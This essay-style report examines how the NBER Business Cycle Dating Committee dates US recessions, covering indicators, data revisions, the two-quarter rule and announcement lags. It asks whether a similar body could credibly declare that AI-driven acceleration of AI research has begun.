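# The NBER Business Cycle Dating Committee as a model for declaring AI acceleration

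## Recession dates, AI acceleration and the question that links them

On 1 December 2008 the Business Cycle Dating Committee, a small group of economists who decide when US recessions began and ended, announced that the US economy had peaked in December 2007 and had been in recession for the eleven months since. The committee belongs to the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private, non-profit and non-partisan research organisation founded in 1920. The NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement December 1, 2008* (2008) sets out which figures the committee examined and where they conflicted.

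Seven people took part in that decision. Robert Hall of Stanford chaired the committee, and the others came from Harvard, Northwestern, MIT, Berkeley and the Conference Board, a business research organisation. An eighth member, Christina Romer, had resigned three days before the call. The NBER's president appoints the members, and no law gives the committee its role. Hall chaired it from 1978, when it took its current form, until Valerie Ramey succeeded him in 2024. Kristin Forbes of MIT, one of the newer members, had earlier sat on the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee and the White House Council of Economic Advisers, according to the NBER's *Kristin Forbes Joins Business Cycle Dating Committee*.

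The committee produces a short list of months, with an explanatory announcement each time it adds one. The NBER's *US Business Cycle Expansions and Contractions* runs from a trough in December 1854 to a trough in April 2020 and contains 34 recessions. NBER researchers dated the earlier ones before the committee existed. Since 1945 the average recession has lasted 10.3 months and the average expansion 64.2 months.

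### Peaks, troughs and the months between them

A peak is the month when a range of economic indicators reach their highest level before a significant decline. A trough is the month when activity reaches a low point before a sustained rise. The time from peak to trough is a recession, which the NBER defines as a significant decline in economic activity, spread across the economy and lasting more than a few months. All other time is expansion, which the NBER's *Business Cycle Dating* describes as the economy's normal state.

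The committee counts the peak month as the last month of the expansion, so the recession begins the month after. With a peak in December 2007 and a trough in June 2009, the recession lasted 18 months, from January 2008 to June 2009. People often say it began in December 2007, which is a month early by the committee's convention.

These terms describe the direction of the economy rather than how well off people are. The economy was officially expanding after the trough of June 2009, but the number of jobs on company payrolls did not pass its earlier peak until May 2014, according to the NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure*. Someone who lost a job in 2008 could still have been looking for work in 2011, well into the expansion.

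A peak is therefore a claim about a regime change, a shift from one lasting pattern of behaviour to another. Nobody can recognise a peak from a single month's figures, because whether a month was the highest depends on what comes after it. The NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement January 7, 2008* (2008) still listed March 2001 as the latest peak and November 2001 as the latest trough. The committee later concluded that the United States was already a week into a recession when the memo was issued.

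### Why the figures are noisy

Part of the difficulty is that the economy has no single gauge. The committee looks at several, and in 2007 and 2008 they turned at different times:

| Measure | What it covers | When it peaked |
|---|---|---|
| Real gross domestic income (GDI) | Income from all production, quarterly | Third quarter of 2007 |
| Employment, household survey | People in work | November 2007 |
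| Employment, payroll survey | Filled jobs, from a large survey of employers | December 2007 |
| Real personal income less transfers | Income without government transfer payments | December 2007 |
| Industrial production | Manufacturing, mining and utilities | January 2008 |
| Real manufacturing and trade sales | Goods only, imports included | June 2008 |
| Real gross domestic product (GDP) | Value of all production, quarterly | Temporary peak in the third quarter of 2007, then a higher level in the second quarter of 2008 |

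Some of the spread comes from what each measure covers. Sales of goods leave out services, and industrial production leaves out services and government. But GDP and GDI should be equal, since every dollar spent on output is income for somebody. They differ because statisticians estimate them from partly independent sources. In 2008 the gap was wide enough that the NBER committee wrote that the two did "not speak clearly" about the date of a peak. One-off events also add noise. Industrial production rose somewhat in October 2008, in the middle of a steep fall, because oil producers were starting up again after hurricanes.

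The figures also change after publication, through corrections called data revisions. The set of figures available on a given day is called a data vintage. The US government first publishes GDP for January to March in late April, revises it in each of the next two months, and may revise it again later. In *What is a Recession and Who Decided When It Started?* (2008), a briefing for members of Congress, the Congressional Research Service warned that a first estimate showing a fall in GDP could later be revised to a rise. An economist who had relied on the early vintage to declare a recession would then have based it on a decline that never happened. Ten days after its December 2008 announcement, the committee corrected it by replacing one of the price adjustments for the sales series, which did not change the date of the peak.

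### AI research that speeds up AI research

This report also concerns a possible regime change in AI R&D, the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. That work includes collecting data, devising training methods and designing better hardware. AI R&D acceleration is a rise in the pace of AI progress, and it is AI-attributable to the extent that using AI in AI R&D causes it.

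AI can speed up its own development when a company's staff use a model to write code, build training material and grade the output of other models. The next model arrives sooner or turns out better, takes over more of the work, and so speeds up development of the one after it. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop on this subject held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown University. A machine-learning researcher there said that on well-chosen tasks AI models could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. An employee of a leading AI company described using internal tools to produce about a thousand reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises and receives a score. These are anecdotes about tasks that suited the tools, and the same report cites a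 study in which AI assistance slowed programmers down.

Whether the loop compounds depends on bottlenecks. If some part of research stays slow because it needs human judgement or scarce computing power, speeding up the rest helps less and less. If no such part persists, each advance could speed up the next. The workshop's participants tended to expect either rapid movement towards heavy automation or a much earlier plateau. More recently, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems and their developers, examined Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. It concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with much of the gain due to AI, as KSL reported in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

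Claims of this kind rest largely on two yardsticks. A capabilities index combines a model's results on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, into one score. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic has its own version, the AECI, which The Indian Express describes in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

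The other measure, METR's time horizon, is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR hired programmers and timed them. One task, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, took people about eight hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. The horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, published by The Decoder in December 2025, gives that model's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50 per cent success rate and 27 minutes at 80 per cent.

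These measures also give conflicting results. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI fitted eight candidate curves to each of four measures and tested which best predicted results not used in the fitting. Progress sped up on the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed a steady trend, though Epoch AI had only about a year of older data for it and might have missed a break. The three measures that sped up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and where companies have concentrated their training. An economist would ask whether the change has spread across the economy or is confined to one sector.

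Epoch AI's result is evidence of acceleration, but attributing that acceleration to AI requires separate evidence. The speed-up coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning. People could have produced both developments without any help from AI.

Anthropic's index and Epoch AI's index, the ECI, do not always move together. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, could not get a clear explanation of the difference. His best guess was that Anthropic's index contains more programming and agentic tasks (those in which a model acts on its own over many steps), while the ECI depends more on advanced mathematics. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* argued that Anthropic appeared to have made half a year's normal progress in two months with Claude Mythos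 Preview, and asked whether this was a temporary boost or the start of a faster trend. Economists face a similar question after two bad months of payrolls, which could be a temporary dip or the start of a recession.

In two ways, the AI evidence is worse than any the committee works with. First, the committee uses published statistics that anyone can download and check, while Toner and colleagues found that outsiders studying AI depend almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Second, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR post from two weeks later, that the capabilities that matter most for AI research are getting harder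 to measure as they improve.

### Three jobs for a declaration

Could a body like the NBER's committee credibly declare that AI R&D acceleration has begun, and do so in time? That depends on whether the declaration is meant to record a date, settle a dispute or trigger action. A body that does one of these well may do another badly.

The committee was built to record dates. To compare recessions, economists need to agree on when each one started and ended. Delay does them little harm, and the Congressional Research Service remarked that economists may not be inconvenienced if a chronology takes time to establish. An error does more harm, because it passes into every study that uses the list. So a body that only records dates should wait as long as waiting makes the date more accurate. Historians of AI may one day want a similar list, but there is no urgent need for it.

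A committee can settle a dispute only if the people who disagree accept it as the judge. When the NBER committee announced a recession in December 2008, there was little dispute left about whether the economy was in trouble. The Atlanta Fed, one of the regional banks of the US central bank, wrote in its blog post *Do you see what they see?* (2008) that the committee had "declared—or, perhaps more accurately, confirmed" the contraction. The committee did settle the month the contraction began, on which its own indicators differed by more than half a year.

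METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An accepted third party could in principle rule on that question, because the models either had or had not crossed the threshold by a given day. The disagreement between the two camps at the 2025 workshop is harder to rule on. It is partly about the future, and Toner and colleagues doubt that new data would resolve it, because the camps start from different assumptions about how AI research works. The NBER's committee does not attempt rulings of that kind. It dates a peak once it is confident that a recession has occurred, and if activity then picks up straight away, it dates a new expansion.

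Speed matters most when a declaration is meant to trigger action, because it has to reach the people who can act while acting still helps. False alarms, which signal a regime change that has not happened, also do harm. The Congressional Research Service has warned that policymakers who hope to soften a recession "cannot wait for an 'official' declaration", because by then the recession may be over. The 2020 recession had already ended when the committee announced its February peak on 8 June, and the committee later dated the trough to April.

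Governments can tolerate this delay for recessions because they usually know from other signs that the economy is shrinking well before the committee confirms it. Participants in the 2025 workshop worried about a scenario without such early signs, in which AI research speeds up enormously in secret inside companies and outsiders notice little until the resulting systems are in use outside those companies.

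## How the committee decides that a recession has begun

The committee first decides whether the economy has fallen far enough to count as a recession, and only then looks for the peak, the month in which the fall began. To make the first decision, members imagine that the economy starts to recover immediately after the latest available figures (Hall, Feldstein and colleagues, 2001, *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement November 26, 2001*). If the episode would still count as a recession, they go on to date the peak.

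In 2001 the committee was not sure that the contraction was large enough to count as a recession until the October figures arrived. By October employment had fallen by about 0.7 per cent, roughly two-thirds of the fall in an average recession, and industrial production had fallen by close to 6 per cent, more than average. The committee then announced a peak in March 2001. The October employment figure was the first to reflect the attacks of 11 September, and the committee wrote that without the attacks the decline might have been too mild to qualify.

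### Depth, diffusion and duration

Depth is how far economic activity falls. The NBER's definition requires a "significant" decline but gives no number, so the committee compares the current fall with earlier ones. In the six recessions before 2001, industrial production fell by an average of 4.6 per cent and employment by 1.1 per cent. The committee does not treat these averages as minimums, and in 2001 it declared a recession when employment had fallen by less than 1.1 per cent.

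Diffusion is how widely the fall spreads. A slump in a single industry does not count as a recession. According to the figures available in November 2001, industrial production had peaked in September 2000, six months before the date the committee chose. But manufacturing is a fairly small part of the US economy, and for several months the rest of the economy grew faster than manufacturing shrank, so total employment kept rising. The committee considered an earlier date but chose March 2001, when the economy as a whole peaked.

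Duration is how long the fall lasts. "More than a few months" has no precise meaning, though before 2020 the shortest recession on the NBER's list lasted six months, in the first half of 1980. Duration is also the hardest criterion to apply early, because nobody knows during a fall how long it will continue. The committee avoids this problem by imagining that recovery begins immediately and counting only the decline that has already happened.

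The NBER says that an episode must meet each criterion to some degree, but that an extreme reading on one can partly make up for a weak reading on another. By that wording, a collapse in one industry would presumably not count as a recession, no matter how deep it was.

### The two-month recession of 2020

The committee relied on this trade-off in June 2020. In the NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement June 8, 2020* (2020), it acknowledged that a recession usually lasts more than a few months, but concluded that the fall in employment and production was so large and widespread that the episode was a recession even if it proved shorter than earlier ones. The recession lasted two months, from the February peak to the April trough, making it the shortest on record in the US, as the committee noted in the NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement July 19, 2021* (2021).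 The economy lost 22 million jobs, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. recession in 2020 lasted two months, academic panel says* (2021).

The committee normally regards the payroll survey as the most reliable estimate of employment, but the survey counts people who are paid while not at work. In spring 2020, many workers were suddenly on paid furlough, so the survey overstated the number of people working. The committee therefore also used the household survey, which leaves out furloughed workers.

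Neither survey could capture the second half of March, because both cover the week or pay period that includes the 12th of the month. For that gap the committee turned to new claims for unemployment insurance. It usually gives these little weight, and in 2001 Hall and colleagues had dismissed them as noisy and closer to a forecast than a measurement. But claims reached unprecedented levels in the weeks ending 21 and 28 March 2020, which the committee took as evidence that employment had collapsed between the survey week and the end of the month. Consumer spending was also unusually informative, because it accounted for a very large part of the fall in GDP in early 2020, compared with a small part in a normal recession.

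Under a formula with a six-month minimum, the committee would have had to leave out a fall that it considered unprecedented in size. The drawback of judgement is that nobody could work out beforehand how the committee would treat a three-month fall half as deep, because it never stated how deep a short fall must be to count as a recession.

### Six monthly series and no fixed weights

To choose the month of a peak or trough, the committee looks mainly at six monthly series:

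| Series | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nonfarm payroll employment | Filled jobs outside farming, from a survey of employers | Includes workers on paid furlough |
| Household-survey employment | People in work, from a survey of households | Noisier than the payroll survey |
| Real personal income less transfers | Income after inflation, without government payments that do not arise from production | Has barely fallen in many recessions |
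| Real personal consumption expenditures | Household spending after inflation, roughly 70 per cent of GDP | Usually falls much less than the rest of GDP |
| Real manufacturing and trade sales | Sales by manufacturers, wholesalers and retailers, after inflation | Mainly goods |
| Industrial production | Output of factories, mines and utilities | A shrinking part of the economy |

The committee has no fixed rule about how much weight each series gets or which other measures it may consult. One reason is that weights that gave the right month in one recession could easily give the wrong month in another. In 1973, employment peaked 11 months after the month the NBER chose as the peak. In 1980, sales peaked 10 months before the chosen month and industrial production 7 months before. In 1981, employment and industrial production both peaked in the chosen month.

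The series are also misleading for different reasons each time. Real income kept rising after March 2001, even as employers cut jobs, because productivity was growing fast and imports, especially oil, were getting cheaper. Christina and David Romer, who were both on the committee when they wrote *NBER Business Cycle Dating* (2019), defend some role for judgement on these grounds. They also give the example of extreme weather or a terrorist attack, whose effects have little to do with the usual cycle. But they think the definition is too vague, because it does not explain what "significant" means, how many months are "more than a few", or roughly how much each series matters. They would like the NBER to publish approximate numbers for these and see little downside.

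The committee dates the quarter of each peak and trough separately, relying heavily on GDP and GDI, which are only available quarterly. It gives the two equal weight and considers them the most reliable comprehensive estimates of production. The gap between them mattered most in the recessions of 2001 and 2007–09. In December 2008, GDP was the only evidence before the committee that did not clearly confirm a recession.

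The committee has been flexible even about a rule it once described as firm. In the NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement July 17, 2003* (2003), the committee said that NBER researchers had followed "without exception" the rule that if a turning point falls in the middle month of a quarter, that quarter is the quarterly turning point. In 2020 the committee placed the monthly peak in February, the middle month of the first quarter, but chose the fourth quarter of 2019 as the quarterly peak. The choice made sense because the collapse in March had dragged the first quarter well below the one before. The committee explained the choice by citing a long-standing policy of dating months and quarters separately and did not mention the older rule.

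### Two falling quarters of GDP

Journalists often define a recession as two consecutive quarters of falling real GDP, and most other advanced economies use this rule. The US recession of 2001 is a good test of the rule because the GDP figures for that year were revised so much.

Four days after the committee announced the March 2001 peak, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the government agency that compiles GDP, released new estimates showing that GDP had grown slightly in the second quarter and fallen in the third (*Gross Domestic Product*, 2001). In July 2002 the agency revised the figures to show three falling quarters (Herald-Standard, 2002). The *Summary of the Revisions to the National Income and Product Accounts* gave the average fall over those quarters as 0.8 per cent at an annual rate. A later revision showed growth in the second quarter again (Associated Press, *Figures show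 '01 slowdown may not have been recession*).

| Figures as of | First quarter of 2001 | Second quarter | Third quarter | Two falling quarters in a row? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2001 | Growth | +0.3% | −1.1% | No |
| 31 July 2002 | −0.6% | −1.6% | −0.3% | Yes |
| Later revision | −0.5% | +1.2% | −1.4% | No |

*Changes in real GDP at annual rates.*

An economist using the two-quarter rule would have found no recession in November 2001, a recession in the summer of 2002, and no recession after a later revision to the GDP data. The committee kept its March 2001 date throughout.

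Between the two revisions, *The NBER's Business-Cycle Dating Procedure* (Hall, Feldstein and colleagues, 2003) used the 2002 figures to argue against the two-quarter rule. Under that rule, nobody could have declared the recession until August 2002, nine months after the committee did. The paper also noted that 2001 now fitted the usual pattern of two or more quarters of falling GDP. After the next revision, 2001 no longer fitted that pattern, which strengthened the argument against the rule.

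The NBER has other objections to the rule, which would apply even if GDP figures were never revised. GDP is only one measure of economic activity, and the rule ignores GDI. Two tiny consecutive falls would satisfy the rule without amounting to a significant decline. The committee also mainly wants to identify the month in which a recession began, and quarterly figures are too coarse for that.

Jeffrey Frankel, a Harvard economist who was on the committee in 2001 and 2003, wrote in The Guardian's *The US Is Officially in Recession Thanks to The Corona Virus Crisis* (2020) that the two-quarter rule is simple and automatic, looks more objective than the rulings of unelected academics, and can be applied by anyone. But governments that use it sometimes have to retract a declared recession. The United Kingdom's 2011–12 recession, for example, disappeared when statisticians revised the country's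 GDP in June 2013. Frankel also thought a later US revision settled the argument over whether 2022 had been a recession. He estimated that the two-quarter rule would have delayed the call on the 2008 recession by another year and a half.

The committee's dates are stable partly because it is reluctant to reconsider them. In 2003 members discussed whether the GDP revisions pointed to an earlier peak than March 2001, but put the question off until the next major revision. The committee has not changed any date since 1978. Romer and Romer argue that it should be as willing to revise its dates as statistical agencies are to revise GDP, though they expect any changes to the post-war dates to be small.

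### A recovery without jobs

Deciding when the 2001 recession ended was harder than deciding that it had begun. By July 2003 real GDP was 3.3 per cent above its old peak, and real income and sales had also passed their old peaks. But employment had not begun to recover. Since November 2001 employers had cut almost a million jobs, and the unemployment rate had risen from 5.6 to 6.4 per cent. Productivity was growing so quickly that companies could produce more with fewer workers.

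The committee calls a trough only when it is confident that any new downturn would be a separate recession and not a continuation of the old one. In 2003, a new downturn would have been a separate recession judged by output, which had fully recovered, but a continuation of the 2001 recession judged by employment, which had not. In April 2003, when employment was about 2 million below its peak, Hall and colleagues wrote that they needed more time.

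In July the committee relied on output to date the trough to November 2001, calling real GDP "the single best measure of economic activity". In November 2001 it had given GDP "relatively little weight" and called employment "probably the single most reliable indicator". CNN/Money's *Recession still not formally over* (2002) reported that payroll employment was still the committee's most important measure in August 2002.

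The two positions are fairly easy to reconcile. In 2001 the committee was trying to identify a month, and GDP is quarterly. In 2003 it was mainly asking whether the economy had recovered, for which a quarterly figure was good enough. It also checked its choice against past decisions. Across the post-war period, turning points in GDP were never very far from the NBER's dates, while turning points in employment were ten months or more away at the 1973 peak and the 1991 trough. The committee noted that the check used revised data, so the revisions might explain some of the agreement.

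Still, the choice was not obvious to the members. The Congressional Research Service's *The "Jobless Recovery" From the 2001 Recession* cites a Wall Street Journal article reporting that they disagreed mainly about employment.

After deciding that the recession was over, the committee had to pick the month it ended. Monthly estimates of GDP and sales were lowest in September 2001. The committee rejected September because income, employment and industrial production were all substantially lower in October and November, and because part of the weakness in September came from the September 11 attacks. The NBER discounts temporary disruptions such as strikes. December was unlikely because GDP had grown strongly over the fourth quarter as a whole. The committee chose November because industrial production and sales fell sharply, and employment fell moderately, between October and November.

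The committee again gave output more weight than jobs when it dated the trough of the 2007–09 recession to June 2009, eight months before payroll employment reached its low.

### Measurement without theory

The practice of judging many series together, without saying what causes recessions, is older than the committee. Arthur Burns and Wesley Mitchell of the NBER set it out in their 1946 book *Measuring Business Cycles*. The economist Tjalling Koopmans reviewed the book in 1947 under the title *Measurement Without Theory*, which became a standard criticism of the NBER's approach. He compared Burns and Mitchell to Johannes Kepler, who found regularities in the orbits of the planets before Isaac Newton explained them. Koopmans thought the precedent was promising but doubted that economics could follow it, because Newton could also draw on Galileo's experiments and economists cannot experiment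 on a whole economy. Economists do already know something about why consumers and businesses act as they do, and Koopmans thought it wasteful to ignore this.

One of Koopmans's complaints was about how Burns and Mitchell chose what to measure. To test whether business cycles had changed over time, they used seven series, including pig iron production, orders for railway freight cars and railway share prices. They justified the selection in a few lines. But which series matter depends on what causes fluctuations and how they affect people. Koopmans pointed out that large swings in short-term interest rates may be unimportant if employment stays steady.

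He also argued that measurement of this kind could not guide policy, because a pattern in economic data lasts only as long as the behaviour behind it. Someone who does not know what produces the pattern cannot tell when it will break or how a new policy would change it. Finally, he argued that random shocks accumulate and make every cycle look different, so researchers cannot detect a real change in the pattern without a hypothesis about how the randomness arises. Burns and Mitchell had averaged whole cycles, which discarded much of the information in the monthly data. The review started a long argument, which Hongo's *T.C. Koopmans "Measurement without Theory" (1947)* traces through Koopmans's 1949 exchange with the economist Rutledge Vining.

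The point about policy is a weak objection to the committee, which does not forecast or give advice. It would be a stronger objection to a body that had to say whether AI was causing faster progress in AI research, because carefully dating a speed-up would not show what caused it.

Koopmans's complaint about the choice of series has held up better, because the NBER's list has changed a lot. Romer and Romer traced its history. Researchers set the dates before 1929 largely from written accounts of business conditions and a few indexes with the long-run trend removed. For the Depression they consulted forty series, including freight car loadings and the number of business failures. A list from 1950 still included wholesale prices and bank debits, which rise with inflation even when the economy is shrinking. In 1972 the NBER economist Solomon Fabricant warned that inflation made such figures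 misleading, and he used only inflation-adjusted series to date the start of a recession to 1969. Earlier researchers used unemployment extensively, but it dropped off the list after the mid-1970s. It often starts rising before the peak and keeps rising after the trough. Since 1978 the committee has relied on broad measures of real activity.

As a result, the 34 recessions on the NBER's list were not all identified by the same criteria. Romer and Romer want the NBER to either redo the dates before the Great Depression or present them separately.

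### Falling activity or rising slack

In the same paper, Romer and Romer raise a more basic objection to the NBER's definition of a recession as a fall in economic activity. They would define it as a large and rapid rise in economic slack, the gap between what an economy could normally produce and what it does produce. Slack also shows up as unemployment above its normal rate.

Economic activity can fall because the economy has slipped below its normal level or because the normal level itself has dropped, for example when the population shrinks. Romer and Romer think economists and the public use "recession" to mean only the first. In the post-war United States, normal output has grown at a fairly steady, moderate pace, so total activity has fallen only when slack rose quickly enough to outweigh that growth. Counting any fall in activity as a recession therefore identifies almost the same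 recessions as counting only falls below normal, and so does a statistical model that sorts quarters into two regimes.

Where normal growth is slow, defining a recession as a fall in activity can identify recessions that a definition based on slack would not. Japan's normal output grew by only about 0.8 per cent a year between 2012 and 2019, according to the Bank of Japan, so ordinary fluctuations often made GDP fall. The first definition would identify four possible recessions in those eight years. Unemployment did not rise in any of them and drifted downwards throughout. On the slack definition, only one, a sharp fall in the second quarter of 2014, would be a serious candidate. Romer and Romer found similar episodes in France, Germany and Italy. They do not claim that the NBER's committee would have called all four Japanese episodes recessions, since it looks at more than GDP.

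The proposal would also have eased the problem of 2003. Output and employment have different long-run trends, so one can rise for years while the other falls. Slack in output and slack in the labour market have no such trends and usually move together.

Fabricant had considered a similar idea in 1972, and had also considered defining a recession as a sustained fall in the growth rate relative to its long-term trend. The second definition is the closest to what a body dating AI acceleration would need, because a speed-up in research is also a change in a growth rate and doesn't require a fall in the level of activity.

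The main drawback of the slack definition is that nobody can observe normal output. Romer and Romer used the Congressional Budget Office's estimates, and a committee that relied on such estimates would have to defend them as well as its own judgement. Romer and Romer accept that any definition based on a theory may need changing when the theory improves, but they still prefer having a theory to having none.

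The NBER counts the downturn at the end of the Second World War as a recession. Employment fell by 7.3 per cent during 1945, and GDP fell by 12.3 per cent between 1945 and 1946. Both falls were larger than in the recession of 2007–09. But the economy's normal capacity fell too, because many women left the labour force, some against their will, and factories built for war could not immediately make what people wanted to buy. Unemployment rose only from 1.1 to 4.0 per cent. Romer and Romer suggest that, under a definition based on slack, there may have been no recession in 1945.

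## Why the announcement comes months after the date

The committee has announced twelve turning points since 1978. NBER researchers made no formal announcements before that, so the record of delays begins in 1980. The table uses the NBER's dates. Its last column compares the date each peak was announced with the date the same recession ended.

| Peak | Announced | Lag (months) | Trough | Announced | Lag (months) | When the committee announced the peak |
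|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1980 | 3 June 1980 | 5 | July 1980 | 8 July 1981 | 12 | 1 month before the trough |
| July 1981 | 6 January 1982 | 6 | November 1982 | 8 July 1983 | 8 | 10 months before the trough |
| July 1990 | 25 April 1991 | 9 | March 1991 | 22 December 1992 | 21 | 1 month after the trough |
| March 2001 | 26 November 2001 | 8 | November 2001 | 17 July 2003 | 20 | In the month of the trough |
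| December 2007 | 1 December 2008 | 12 | June 2009 | 20 September 2010 | 15 | 6 months before the trough |
| February 2020 | 8 June 2020 | 4 | April 2020 | 19 July 2021 | 15 | 2 months after the trough |

On average, the committee announces a peak about 7 months after it occurs and a trough about 15 months after. In 1991 and 2020 the recession was already over when the committee announced that it had begun, and in 2001 it ended in the month of the announcement. Only the two longest recessions, in 1981–82 and 2007–09, continued for several months after the announcement.

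The committee has been slower to announce troughs than peaks. On 8 July 1981, it announced that the 1980 recession had ended a year earlier. The next peak turned out to be July 1981, so the recovery was already in its last month when the committee announced it.

### Publication and revision

Part of the delay is the time it takes to publish statistics. When Hall and colleagues issued a memo on 10 April 2003, they had employment figures up to March, income and industrial production up to February, and sales up to January. GDP figures take longer. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that anyone relying on two falling quarters would have to wait until August to establish that a recession had begun in January. But the committee relies mainly on monthly series to date a peak, so publication explains a month or two of the lag. When the committee met on 28 November 2008, for example,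 it already had industrial production for October.

The committee also gives statisticians time to correct their first estimates. In November 2001 the payroll survey showed that employers had added 287,000 jobs between December 2000 and March 2001, the month the committee chose as the peak. Revised figures showed less than a third of that growth, with employment peaking in February. Those numbers come from the White House's 2004 *Economic Report of the President*, as quoted on an economics blog in Econbrowser's *With revised data, when did the last recession begin?*

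Waiting a few more months would not have caught this revision. In April 2003 Hall and colleagues still dated the employment peak to March 2001. The NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement October 21, 2003* (2003) gives the February peak, almost two years after the committee had set the date. Waiting protects the committee from early corrections, but statisticians keep revising the data for years.

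### Why troughs take longer than peaks

Most of the lag comes from waiting to see what the economy does next. Before announcing a peak, the committee has to decide whether the decline so far would count as a recession even if it ended immediately. Monthly figures are volatile, so it can take several to establish that a trend has changed.

The second half of 1979 shows why the committee cannot announce a peak quickly. The Commerce Department's index of coincident indicators, which combines several series that move with the economy, was almost flat from March 1979 to January 1980 and then fell sharply, as Romer and Romer recount. The committee issued memos in July, October and December 1979, according to the NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcements*, but it did not announce a peak. Growth could still have resumed. Also, when activity is flat around a turning point, the NBER's convention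 is to date the turning point to the end of the flat period, so the committee could not have named the month until that period was over.

The 1980 downturn was steep once it began, and the committee announced the peak within five months. The government had not yet recorded any decline in real gross national product, then the main measure of output, but so many monthly series were falling that the committee decided not to wait for the next quarter's figure. The only faster announcement came in 2020, when the fall was even steeper. When the Commerce Department began publishing the NBER's dates in 1961, it told readers not to expect a turning point to be identified until at least six months after it occurred. Only the 1980 and 2020 announcements have come sooner.

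Before announcing a trough, the committee needs to be confident that any new downturn would be a separate recession. That depends on how long and how strong the recovery has been, and recoveries are usually slower than recessions. Romer and Romer describe post-war unemployment as rising in brief bursts and then always falling more slowly than it rose. So the committee may see enough of a decline in economic activity in six months to declare a recession, but need more than a year of recovery to declare it over.

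If the committee announced a trough too early and the economy then shrank again, it would have to withdraw the trough or list two recessions where there had been one. It had to choose between one recession and two in the early 1980s, when economic activity fell, recovered for a year and fell again. It counted two, partly because the main indicators had rebounded strongly in late 1980 and early 1981.

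CNN/Money (2002) reported in August that the committee thought payroll employment had stabilised, which suggested that the recession might be over. The committee still declined to declare an end because the data might be revised and the economy might contract again. Employment then fell for most of the rest of the year. After a rise in January 2003, employers cut 465,000 jobs in February and March. An announcement in August 2002 would have been right that the recession had ended, but it would have relied on an improvement in employment that disappeared within months.

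### The 2007–09 recession

The committee explained in its memo of 7 January 2008 that it tends to identify a peak many months after it happens. The data for the first half of 2008 show why. They were too mixed for anyone to be sure the economy had peaked.

Employers cut jobs in every month of the first half of 2008, but other indicators were mixed. The household survey showed employment rising temporarily in April, and real income fluctuated just below its December level until June. Industrial production fell until May and then rose slightly for two months. Sales of goods reached a new high in June. GDP grew at a 0.8 per cent pace in the first quarter and 2.8 per cent in the second, according to IndustryWeek's *Officially, U.S. in Recession Since December 2007*, although analysts thought tax rebates might have raised the figures by increasing consumer spending. At the end of June, employment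 had been falling for six months while GDP was at a record high.

After that, the series began to move in the same direction. Real income generally fell from June, and industrial production fell substantially between July and September. By October, industrial production was 4.7 per cent below its January level, and consumer spending was also falling sharply. On 28 November the committee met by conference call and decided that the decline was large enough to be a recession. It announced the December 2007 peak three days later.

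Critics faulted the committee both for taking so long and for not using the two-quarter rule. Frankel (2008), in *NBER Eggheads Finally Proclaim Recession*, pointed out that these criticisms contradict each other. Following the rule would have meant waiting longer, because on 1 December output had not yet fallen for two quarters in a row.

The committee next met on 8 April 2010, in person, which Frankel called infrequent in *NBER Committee Holds Off Declaring Recession's 2009 End Until It is Sure*. Many people expected it to announce that the recession had ended the previous summer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Premature' to say recession has ended, economists' committee says*. Instead, the committee said it was too early to name a trough. The NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement April 12, 2010* (2010) acknowledged that most indicators had turned up but noted that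 many of the figures were preliminary. The committee also reviewed the December 2007 peak and kept it.

In September 2010 the committee dated the trough to June 2009. It had waited for two sets of revisions to the national accounts, published on 30 July and 27 August, which clarified the path of GDP and GDI during 2009 (NBER, *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement September 20, 2010*, 2010). Most indicators were already rising when the committee met about five months before the decision, so those five months of the 15-month lag are the clearest measure of how much revisions can add.

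The average of GDP and GDI was lowest in the second quarter of 2009, and both grew strongly in the fourth quarter, so the committee ruled out any trough after September. To choose the month, it looked at when each monthly series reached its low:

| Series | Low point, as measured in September 2010 |
|---|---|
| Industrial production | June 2009 |
| Real manufacturing and trade sales | June 2009 |
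| Two unofficial estimates of monthly GDP | June 2009 |
| An unofficial estimate of monthly GDI | July 2009 |
| Real personal income less transfers | October 2009 |
| Total hours worked | October 2009 |
| Employment, both surveys | December 2009 |

The forecasting firm Macroeconomic Advisers produced one of the GDP estimates. Committee members James Stock and Mark Watson had produced the other, and the GDI estimate, in their own research.

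The committee did not think the later lows in employment ruled out June 2009 as the trough, because employment had often reached its low after the trough in earlier recessions. After the 2001 recession the gap was 21 months. In September 2010 the committee put the new gap at six months. The NBER now puts it at eight, with payroll employment reaching its low in February 2010. This revision gave the committee no reason to change the trough date, which it had chosen mainly on output.

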